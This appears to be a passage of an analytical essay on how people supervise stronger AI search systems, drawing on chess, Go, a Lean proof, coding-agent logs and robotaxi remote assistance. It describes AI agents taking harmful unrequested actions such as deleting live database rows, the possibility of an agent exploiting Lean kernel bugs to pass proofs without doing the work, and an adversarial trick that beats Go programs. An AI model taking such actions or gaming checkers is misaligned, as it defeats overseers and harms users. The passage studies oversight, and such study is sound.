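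The percentages also give the chance of success when supervision happens in stages, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances are multiplied. If neither role has an advantage, splitting a gap of 400 points into two stages lowers the chance of success from 9% to 24% × 24%, or about 6%. If the game favours the supervisor by 400 points, two stages raise the chance from 50% to 76% × 76%, or about 58%. Stages therefore help most in games that supervisors are already good at.

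These games are simple, and the models were prompted to act as attackers. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. The exact percentages are weak evidence of how well people would supervise real systems, but the differences between games are a good reason to doubt that any single number describes how well a weaker supervisor can do.

### When the advantage is a wider search

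When a debater can read a story that the judge can't, quoting one sentence can settle a dispute, much as a certificate would. An opposing planner can sometimes do the same by showing the dispatcher a faster route, or a closed bridge on the proposed one. Pointing out a closed bridge is probably most like critiquing code, because the reviewer can see the whole program and mainly lacks the time or knowledge to find the fault.

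The story experiments are less informative about cases where the search missed a better option. The researchers always showed the judge two answers, one of which was right. A real supervisor usually sees one proposal, and the best option may not have occurred to either debater. In that case, even a judge who gets every two-way choice right would approve the better of two poor options. To test this, researchers would have to leave the best option out of the answers they show and see whether an opponent finds it and the judge accepts it.

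The opponent has to look in different places from the first system and also recognise a better option when it finds one. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate without private information helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a planner that has compared a million routes by driving time may be no better than the dispatcher at recognising which of them goes past a school safely.

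Help also takes time to read. At normal speed, a 900-word debate takes nearly four minutes, so the dispatcher who receives 1,800 routes an hour could judge about 16 of them this way.

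## Chess, Go and machine-written proofs

Chess is one of the few fields in which researchers have counted how many options both people and machines examine. Every game also has a definite result, so researchers can see how much the extra searching helps.

### How far people look ahead

*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes how players choose a move by thinking of a few candidates, imagining the opponent's replies and their own answers, and judging the resulting positions. In the late 1930s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began asking players to do this aloud, and he reported the results in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965). In the best-known position, five grandmasters mentioned about 35 moves each before deciding, and five strong amateurs mentioned about 31. Both groups looked ahead at most about seven half-moves (a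 half-move is one turn by one side). The grandmasters considered about four first moves, a consideration set of ordinary size, yet they chose clearly better moves than the amateurs.

The usual explanation is that strong players remember typical arrangements of pieces and the moves that go with them, so a good move comes to mind first, as it does for experienced handball players.

Later studies found that stronger players do search more. Neil Charness reported in 1981 that they looked further ahead. In *Adaptive Expert Decision Making* (2004), Campitelli and Gobet used more complicated positions and found that skilled players considered more moves and searched deeper. De Groot's position may not have required much calculation.

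Chess is too complicated for precise estimates of how far people plan, and most laboratory tasks are too simple to need much planning. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, therefore used a game of intermediate complexity, four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares. They fitted a computer model of search to people's moves to find how much search best reproduced them. Players searched deeper as they got better, according to the summary by Gobet and Waters (2023) in *Searching for answers*.

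*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* gives an average of 636 steps of search for experienced players of four-in-a-row, which reaches about five moves deep. This figure and de Groot's 35 measure different things. De Groot counted what players mentioned, and people surely notice more than they say. The 636 is a setting in a model that considers every legal move at each step, and nobody has observed players going through those steps.

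People also choose when to search. According to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, online players think longer in positions where extra thinking is more valuable.

### How far machines look ahead

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine up to 200 million chess positions a second. IBM said in its publicity for the match that Kasparov could examine up to three a second. Deep Blue won the six-game match by one point, a narrow margin given how many more positions it could examine.

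Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in the journal Science in 2018. It examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish did.

| Player | Positions per second | In three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters (moves mentioned) | 0.06 | about 10 |
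| Kasparov, by IBM's estimate | up to 3 | up to 540 |
| AlphaZero | 60,000 | 11 million |
| Stockfish, against AlphaZero | 60 million | 11 billion |
| Deep Blue | up to 200 million | up to 36 billion |

AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, but it used far more computing power on each one because it ran a large neural network on specialised chips. It had also played 44 million games against itself in training, so it had done much of its searching before the match began. Stockfish's developers took a similar approach in 2020, when they added a small neural network that made the program slower per position but stronger overall.

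*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) took this further with a program that doesn't look ahead at all. It scores each legal move once, usually a few dozen in total, and plays the best. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It had learned from positions that Stockfish had analysed, so here too the program depended on an earlier search.

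The model of the overrated winner from the theory of checking shows how judging options more accurately can make up for considering fewer of them. Suppose a chooser's errors are twice as spread out as the options' true values, and the chooser picks the highest-scoring of a million options. On average, the winner's true value is about 2.2 standard deviations above that of the average option. A second chooser, with errors a quarter as large as the first's, gets the same result from about 80 options. The number of options is therefore a poor guide to how well a search will do unless one also knows how accurately the searcher judges them.

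### Players with engines

For some years there was a good argument for keeping people involved in chess. They examined few positions, but judged some of them better than the programs (or *engines*) did.

Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult an engine, and he played the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that they were skilled at making their computers look deeply into the right positions. They were supervising a search, and a good method mattered more than skill at chess.

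By 2014, the advantage of teams of people and engines over engines alone had narrowed. In a tournament that year, the teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42, according to the writer Kevin Kelly. Engines have improved a great deal since, and their ratings are now roughly 800 points above those of the best human players. This comparison is approximate because engines and people rarely play each other. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points below an engine would score about one point in 101 games against it.

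A partner this much weaker can help only a little. Suppose an engine makes a mistake on one move in 100, and its partner spots half of these mistakes and so corrects one move in 200. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the partner does more harm than good by wrongly overruling more than about one sound move in 200. If the engine errs on only one move in 1,000 and the partner still spots half the mistakes, the limit falls to one in 2,000. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to worsen the results of a system that is better than they are.

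People still play this way in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and the rules allow engines. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. The human players may still contribute, perhaps by choosing which lines the engine examines, but a run of draws can't show whether they do.

### Go programs that lose to a trick

The best evidence that a person can exploit a much stronger machine's recurring error comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by surrounding it completely. Programs have been stronger than the best human players since about 2016.

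Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it played badly by ordinary standards. It let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker still won about seven games in ten even when KataGo examined 10 million positions for each move.

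Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without computer help during play. The trick also worked on other leading Go programs. A supervisor who used one of them to check the first program's judgment might therefore have got the same wrong result, that the ring was safe.

People hadn't found the weakness by watching KataGo play. It had played an enormous number of games in public, and its record looked close to perfect because ordinary opponents don't build the positions that expose the weakness. It took a machine searching for failures to find it, and an amateur could then understand and use it. Debate relies on roughly this division of labour.

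The flaw was harder to repair than to find. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training a new attacker against each repaired program.

| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

The repaired programs did much better against the original attack, so anyone who had tested them only against that attack would have concluded that the repair had worked.

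### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that every zero of the function (an input at which the function equals zero) lies on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The release was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

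Five days later Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a much shorter version that he had made with colleagues and Claude. It comes in a compact edition and a longer one for human readers. If a person took ten seconds over each line, for six hours a day, reading them would take this long:

| Version | Lines | Hours | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 47,000 | 7,900 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 833 | 139 |
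| Compact edition | 76,000 | 211 | 35 |

Reading the original would take one person more than 21 years without a day off. Ten seconds a line is also optimistic, because that is 360 lines an hour, and careful reviewers of ordinary computer code do best at 200 or fewer.

A computer needed minutes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker accepted the original in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. (Preparing the proof for them takes longer. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, puts the time to compile the original at 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, and the short version at one or two hours on an ordinary one.)

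The check is fast because the proof, though very long, spells out every step. Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its centre, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. It doesn't have to find the steps, and it needs no built-in knowledge of concepts such as prime numbers.

### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to read that statement to check that it is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a faulty statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean appear to state this, but the statement they make is false, because Lean counts zero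 among the natural numbers and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone had required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, there would be no cases to consider, and a very short proof would pass every check.

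For the Riemann hypothesis, the human part is short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements, or 24 with the list of axioms, and tests the effect of removing each condition. The main statement requires every zero of the zeta function to have a real part of ½, unless the zero is a negative even number or 1. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part isn't ½.

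The exception for 1 shows why definitions matter. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns it a value of about −0.977 there. That number is an accident of how the library defines the function. If it had been 0, a statement without the exception would have been trivially false. An early version lacked the exception, and two mathematicians pointed out the problem.

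These definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts have carefully reviewed. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a note the Lean and Mathlib communities published the day after the release, certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct. To rule out a switch of statements, the communities put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

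People also have to check the axioms, the assumptions a proof starts from. Lean lets users add new ones, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that all 175,187 files compile and pass the kernel.

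### Checking the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding bugs, including in the kernel. De Moura had published two reports on such bugs in August alone. A bug in the kernel would let some false proofs pass, and a machine that searches for whatever passes might find them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing the proof, but hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked.

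Lean's developers long relied on running several checkers written by different people, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. In 2026 they added con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and then proved that the translation follows the same method.

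Some assumptions remain. The proof about con-leche assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Claude wrote con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and helped to write the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that con-leche then checked. Checkers by other people, in several programming languages, also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it less likely that Claude made related mistakes in the proof and in con-leche that went unnoticed. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. They also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that contained no code to execute, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

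The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, and mathematicians could be sure of it within a day. Few human proofs of this length have been checked nearly as thoroughly.

### Correct first, understood later

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, which they can't learn from a kernel's approval. Alpöge's release was Lean code, and only one of its files had comments, according to Jay. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long, which would take 265 hours to read at an hour a page, and it was still incomplete. Although the Lean code proves everything, the guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other claims and proved none of them outright.

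The shorter version shows that a successful check reveals little about alternative proofs. Every checker that accepted the 17 million lines was right, but none of their checks could have shown that a proof about 220 times shorter was possible. Volunteers had tried to shorten the original by automatically deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. Jay reports that this would have removed at most 8%, and the result never compiled. To produce the shorter version, Sernau's team had to rewrite and reorganise the argument.

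It's also unclear which version is best. The compact edition has the fewest lines. The edition that Sernau's team wrote for human readers is four times as long, but it includes explanations and a guide to navigating it. Someone with 211 hours to read might learn more from part of the longer edition.

### A faster method that experts had missed

In another result, from October 2026, people did more of the work. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of a million numbers contains about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> sets of three, but a method taught in algorithms classes takes only about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* numbers, or 10<sup>12</sup> here. Most researchers believed nobody could lower the exponent below 2.

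That belief amounted to a claim that nobody had overlooked a better option. The blog Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints a draft from two years earlier that lists the reasons for it. Many people had tried to find a better option and failed, which the draft admits is not mathematical evidence. For a more famous class of problems, a theorem shows that a fast method for one would give fast methods for all, which makes such a method seem less likely. The blogger wanted a similar theorem for 3SUM but didn't have one.

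Claude then found a faster method. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives its running time as about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>. If one ignores constant factors, that saves about 1% of the time on a list of a million numbers, and the list would need about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers for the method to be twice as fast. Nobody will use it to save time, but it refutes a hypothesis on which researchers had based many other results. It also speeds up the calculation of shortest routes between every pair of points in a network.

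The method depends on an algebraic identity from 1981 and an algorithm from 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention that they had already tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. These two leading experts had the right kind of idea but, like the people who missed the best sum, stopped before reaching the identity that worked, even though it had been in print for more than 40 years. So when experts fail to find something better, even over decades, that is weaker evidence than it seems that nothing better exists.

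The machine's proof was correct but hard to read. It derived known results from scratch instead of citing them, left out many references, and used a method that relied on random choices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the argument, removed the need for randomness and extended the method to harder problems. They also take full responsibility for the paper, which proof-checking software cannot do. Claude verified the main results in Lean.

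In late October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, the belief that a standard logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that within days two researchers had posted their own proofs, which aimed to be simpler but gave a weaker result. It recommends one of these to readers who want to understand the argument. People seem to add most to machine proofs once they know that an argument works and can look for a better way to put it.

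### Hundreds of papers at once

They can't do this for everything. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. The median scientific review takes five hours. At that rate, one person would need 3,610 hours, or about 600 six-hour days, to read them all.

Lean can take over much of that work, but only if somebody has looked at what it checked. Xena reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary of the argument. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside that paper could easily think the computer had confirmed more than it had. Authors have retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, a kind of mistake Lean's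 kernel would have caught.

### Exact definitions of success

Chess, Go and mathematics are unusually favourable settings for supervising a machine that searches quickly, because each defines success exactly. Checkmate wins a chess game, territory decides a Go game, and a formal proof is valid if every step follows the rules. Developers can therefore train a machine on the true result instead of a reviewer's opinion, which a persuasive explanation could sway.

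Writing the definitions takes work, though, even in mathematics. The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short because people had spent years building Mathlib. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of an important kind of mathematical object. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take about 16 hours, and Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

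## Usage records: coding agents and driverless cars

Few workplaces have a checker as dependable as Lean's kernel, and people who supervise coding agents or driverless cars mostly rely on their own judgement. The software they use records much of what they do, such as which commands they approve, when they interrupt and how long they keep an agent waiting. These records cover millions of ordinary decisions, far more than any experiment, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment of whether people decided correctly.

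### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed usage records from a single company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents its employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research teams the figure was 19 hours, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026).

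PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted. They included only sessions that employees had started themselves, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They added the time of any helper agents that an agent started. They assumed that every employee worked 40 hours a week, rather than measuring the hours. If employees worked 50, the ratio would be 4.8 to one.

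A ratio of six to one comes to 240 agent hours per employee per week, which could be six agents running throughout office hours or one or two running day and night. It therefore doesn't mean that each person watches six agents. By the fan-out formula, one person can keep six agents going only if each can run unattended for five times as long as the person then spends attending to it.

### Agents waiting for people

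Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune, in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person to give instructions, confirm a result or decide what to do next. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

People probably are the bottleneck, but the 80% figure overstates how much they limit the agents, because it depends on how many sessions people open. Suppose an agent works for four minutes and then needs four minutes of attention. If someone alternates between two such agents, each waits half the time. If the same person opens five, each agent works for four minutes in every 20 and waits for the other 16, or 80% of the time. The person is fully busy either way, and the agents get the same amount done in total.

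An idle agent also costs much less than an idle employee. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Some of the waiting is supervision, because an agent waits for input while an employee reads its work and thinks about it. A company could therefore reduce its agents' idle time by having people check less.

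The agents also make it hard for people to decide where to look first. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children asking for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees to read everything their agents wrote. They counted the tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces), converted them at 0.75 words per token and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results for several departments.

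| Department | Hours needed to read one person's weekly agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Non-technical employees as a whole would need about half the working week to read all the text. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours a week to read about 6.4 million words, but a week has only 168 hours. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would cover 2.4% of the text.

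Nobody needs to read all of this, since much of an agent's output is likely to be intermediate work, or code that automatic tests can partly check. But judging text takes longer than reading it at 250 words a minute. At the 15 minutes a page that careful review takes, even the marketing department's 12 hours would become 90.

Employees responded by building tools to manage their agents. The study calls this "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for agents, having one agent review another and setting up dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures come from a program that classified a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries as describing either meta-work or the work itself.

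Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time. It is a share of sessions, and a session can take five minutes or five hours. The figure also leaves out the most ordinary kind of supervision, reading an agent's answer in the middle of a task, because that counts as doing the task.

Some meta-work is setting rules beforehand. Dominguez reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents at Anthropic grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. The instructions save people from repeating themselves, but somebody has to keep them consistent and up to date.

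Anthropic sells the agents it studied, and Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. The company hasn't released the data, so nobody else can reproduce the figures. The figures are still useful as an early look at a company that has reorganised its work around agents, but few other companies are likely to have such high ratios yet.

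### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic suggests that many people click through the prompts by reflex and look harder at plans. If so, asking people to make a few meaningful decisions would use their attention better than asking them to make many small ones. But people may also approve most prompts because nearly all the commands are harmless.

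Anthropic's own tests give a rough idea of how many actions are dangerous. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company ran its classifier on 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. The classifier blocked 0.4% of them, which Anthropic counted as false alarms. On a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. Even if every blocked action had been dangerous and the classifier had missed 17% of the dangerous actions here too, only about 0.5% of the 10,000 would have been dangerous.

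A perfect reviewer would have approved 99.5% of those actions. The share rejected would probably be higher among permission prompts, because Claude Code doesn't ask before safe actions such as reading a file. Still, a 97% approval rate isn't in itself a sign of carelessness.

The other 3% of prompts, which users reject, aren't a sign of vigilance either. Anthropic's paid testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven. If users do the same, dangerous commands could account for all the rejections only if more than a fifth of prompts were for dangerous commands. Most rejections probably come from people who wanted something done differently.

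The same could be true of plans. A user who dislikes one choice in a plan may send the whole plan back. Suppose a plan contains 16 independent choices and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a command. The user would then reject 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or 39%, of plans. So the logs could look the same even if people gave each choice in a plan only as much thought as they give each command.

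The approval rates therefore can't show whether people scrutinise plans better. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts blocked no more of the unrequested actions, which is slight evidence against the idea. A better test would plant the same flaw in some users' plans and in other users' commands, then count how many people in each group caught it.

Other records give better reason to worry about prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw.

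Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, where the classifier decides, the figure was 2.4%. These are shares of flagged sessions, so harm is presumably much rarer overall. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the comparison is weak evidence that the classifier is safer. Still, serious harm does get past manual approval in real use.

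### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than newer users do, even though they approve fewer actions one by one.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that run without any manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

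Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but they still leave 91 turns in 100 alone. Whether they interrupt often enough depends on how many of the turns they left alone went wrong, which the study didn't measure.

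Some of the increase may not be extra supervision. Users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correcting.

People interrupt for other reasons too. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they had changed their mind about the task or had already got enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in about three turns in 100.

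Businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models involve people less in harder tasks. The study found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is an example of the coverage problem.

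Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but in a sample of almost a million actions, that is about 8,000.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. These stops mean the supervisor doesn't have to notice every problem, but they work only when the agent detects that it needs help. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

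### Code reviews at other companies

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed Claude Code logs from other companies. It classes a turn as low supervision if a person was active for no more than 30% of the time. This was true of 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but only 9% of the shortest 90%.

Part of this difference arises because the same amount of human work is a smaller share of a longer turn. Three minutes of typing is half of a six-minute turn but only 3% of a 100-minute one. Logs also don't record when people read without typing. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used the messages that seven of the research organisation's staff typed to estimate how long they spent with Claude Code, and it lists this method among its limitations.

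The amount of code is a clearer problem. Long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 lines on average. Careful reviewers work well at 200 lines an hour, so one such turn would take about 59 hours to review.

Somebody may still review the code later. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in 2025 on more than 10,000 developers. On teams that used AI heavily, developers completed 98% more pull requests, and the time spent in review rose by 91%. The average pull request was 154% larger, and bugs per developer rose by 9%.

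Queueing theory predicts longer reviews when more work reaches the same reviewers, though larger changes also take longer to read. If developers produced 98% more changes and only 9% more bugs, bugs per change fell by about 45%, which is more encouraging than the rise in total bugs. But these figures include only bugs that somebody found, and hurried reviewers find fewer. Teams that use AI heavily may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

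Anthropic's workforce study made a more careful comparison, between code that agents wrote and code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed both kinds equally often within 90 days. The number of changes per engineer had meanwhile risen to 5.1 times its December 2025 level.

This is good evidence that agents' code isn't obviously worse. But engineers can only reverse mistakes they have found, and they may know their own code better than an agent's. Also, if there are five times as many changes, the same error rate produces about five times as many errors.

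The amount of code produced is a poor measure of useful work. According to The State of AI, a typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as was usual in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The extra code still adds to reviewers' work, because somebody has to read unnecessary code to find out that it is unnecessary.

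### Remote staff for driverless cars

People in distant offices help driverless taxis when the cars get stuck. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, wrote in November 2023 that people were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time in complicated city traffic. The fan-out formula implies that one person could support 25 to 50 cars at those rates.

Cruise employed about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. An assistant with that many cars would be busy 30% to 80% of the time, which leaves some slack for when several cars need help at once. But the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per car, counting everyone who supported the fleet.

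Waymo, its main rival, has fewer assistants per car. It told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. If the whole fleet is on the road, each assistant covers about 43 cars, which works only if each car needs help less than about 2.3% of the time.

Waymo's remote assistants advise the cars' software but don't drive the cars. When the software is uncertain, it sends an assistant a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The assistant can answer, recommend a lane or suggest a path, and the software then determines how to use the advice. This is nearly the reverse of item-by-item review, because the person makes the proposal and the machine accepts or rejects it. A slow answer therefore usually leaves the car standing still rather than driving on without guidance.

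People can give the wrong answer even when they receive a single question in good time. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly said no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

Fan-out also assumes that machines need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, but some first sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. If 14 of an assistant's 43 cars send requests within the same minute and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car gets its answer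 after about seven minutes, even if the assistant is nearly idle on a normal day.

Assistants mainly hear about problems that a car's software detects. If the software mistakes a closed road for an open one, the error doesn't trigger a request for help, and the records show a trip that needed none.

### Proposals for measuring oversight

Most of what outsiders know about supervision at AI companies comes from what the companies choose to publish. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed that AI developers regularly report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's systems, and how the company divides its computing power.

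It included a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices, monitor the measurements and report incidents. This would partly address the complaint that nobody else can check Anthropic's numbers, though Anthropic would still grant the access.

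*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) gives a more detailed proposal for what to count. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It treats capacity, the oversight a company could provide if it chose to, as a separate quantity. Suppose a laboratory's work needs 1,000 hours of review a month, and its staff have time for 600 but do 400. The gap is 600 hours. The laboratory could close 200 of them with the time its staff already have, but would need more reviewers, better tools or less output to close the other 400.

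Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more work to review, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with the measurements that are easiest to collect, such as how researchers spend their time, what agents have permission to do, and how often AI is used in high-stakes decisions. Recording incidents in which an AI system subverts its instructions or safeguards takes more effort, and reviewing how well past oversight worked takes the most. They recommend reading the measurements together. For example, heavier use of AI in important decisions might be fine on its own, but would be worrying if the number of defects in AI-generated work was also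 rising.

### Errors nobody noticed

Chan and colleagues point out that little data exists on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Ordinary logs can't supply this data because they contain only detected errors. If reported errors fall, the agents may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two people review the same work independently. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 16, and ten of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so the second reviewer's 16 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 32. Together the two found 26, so both probably missed about six. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

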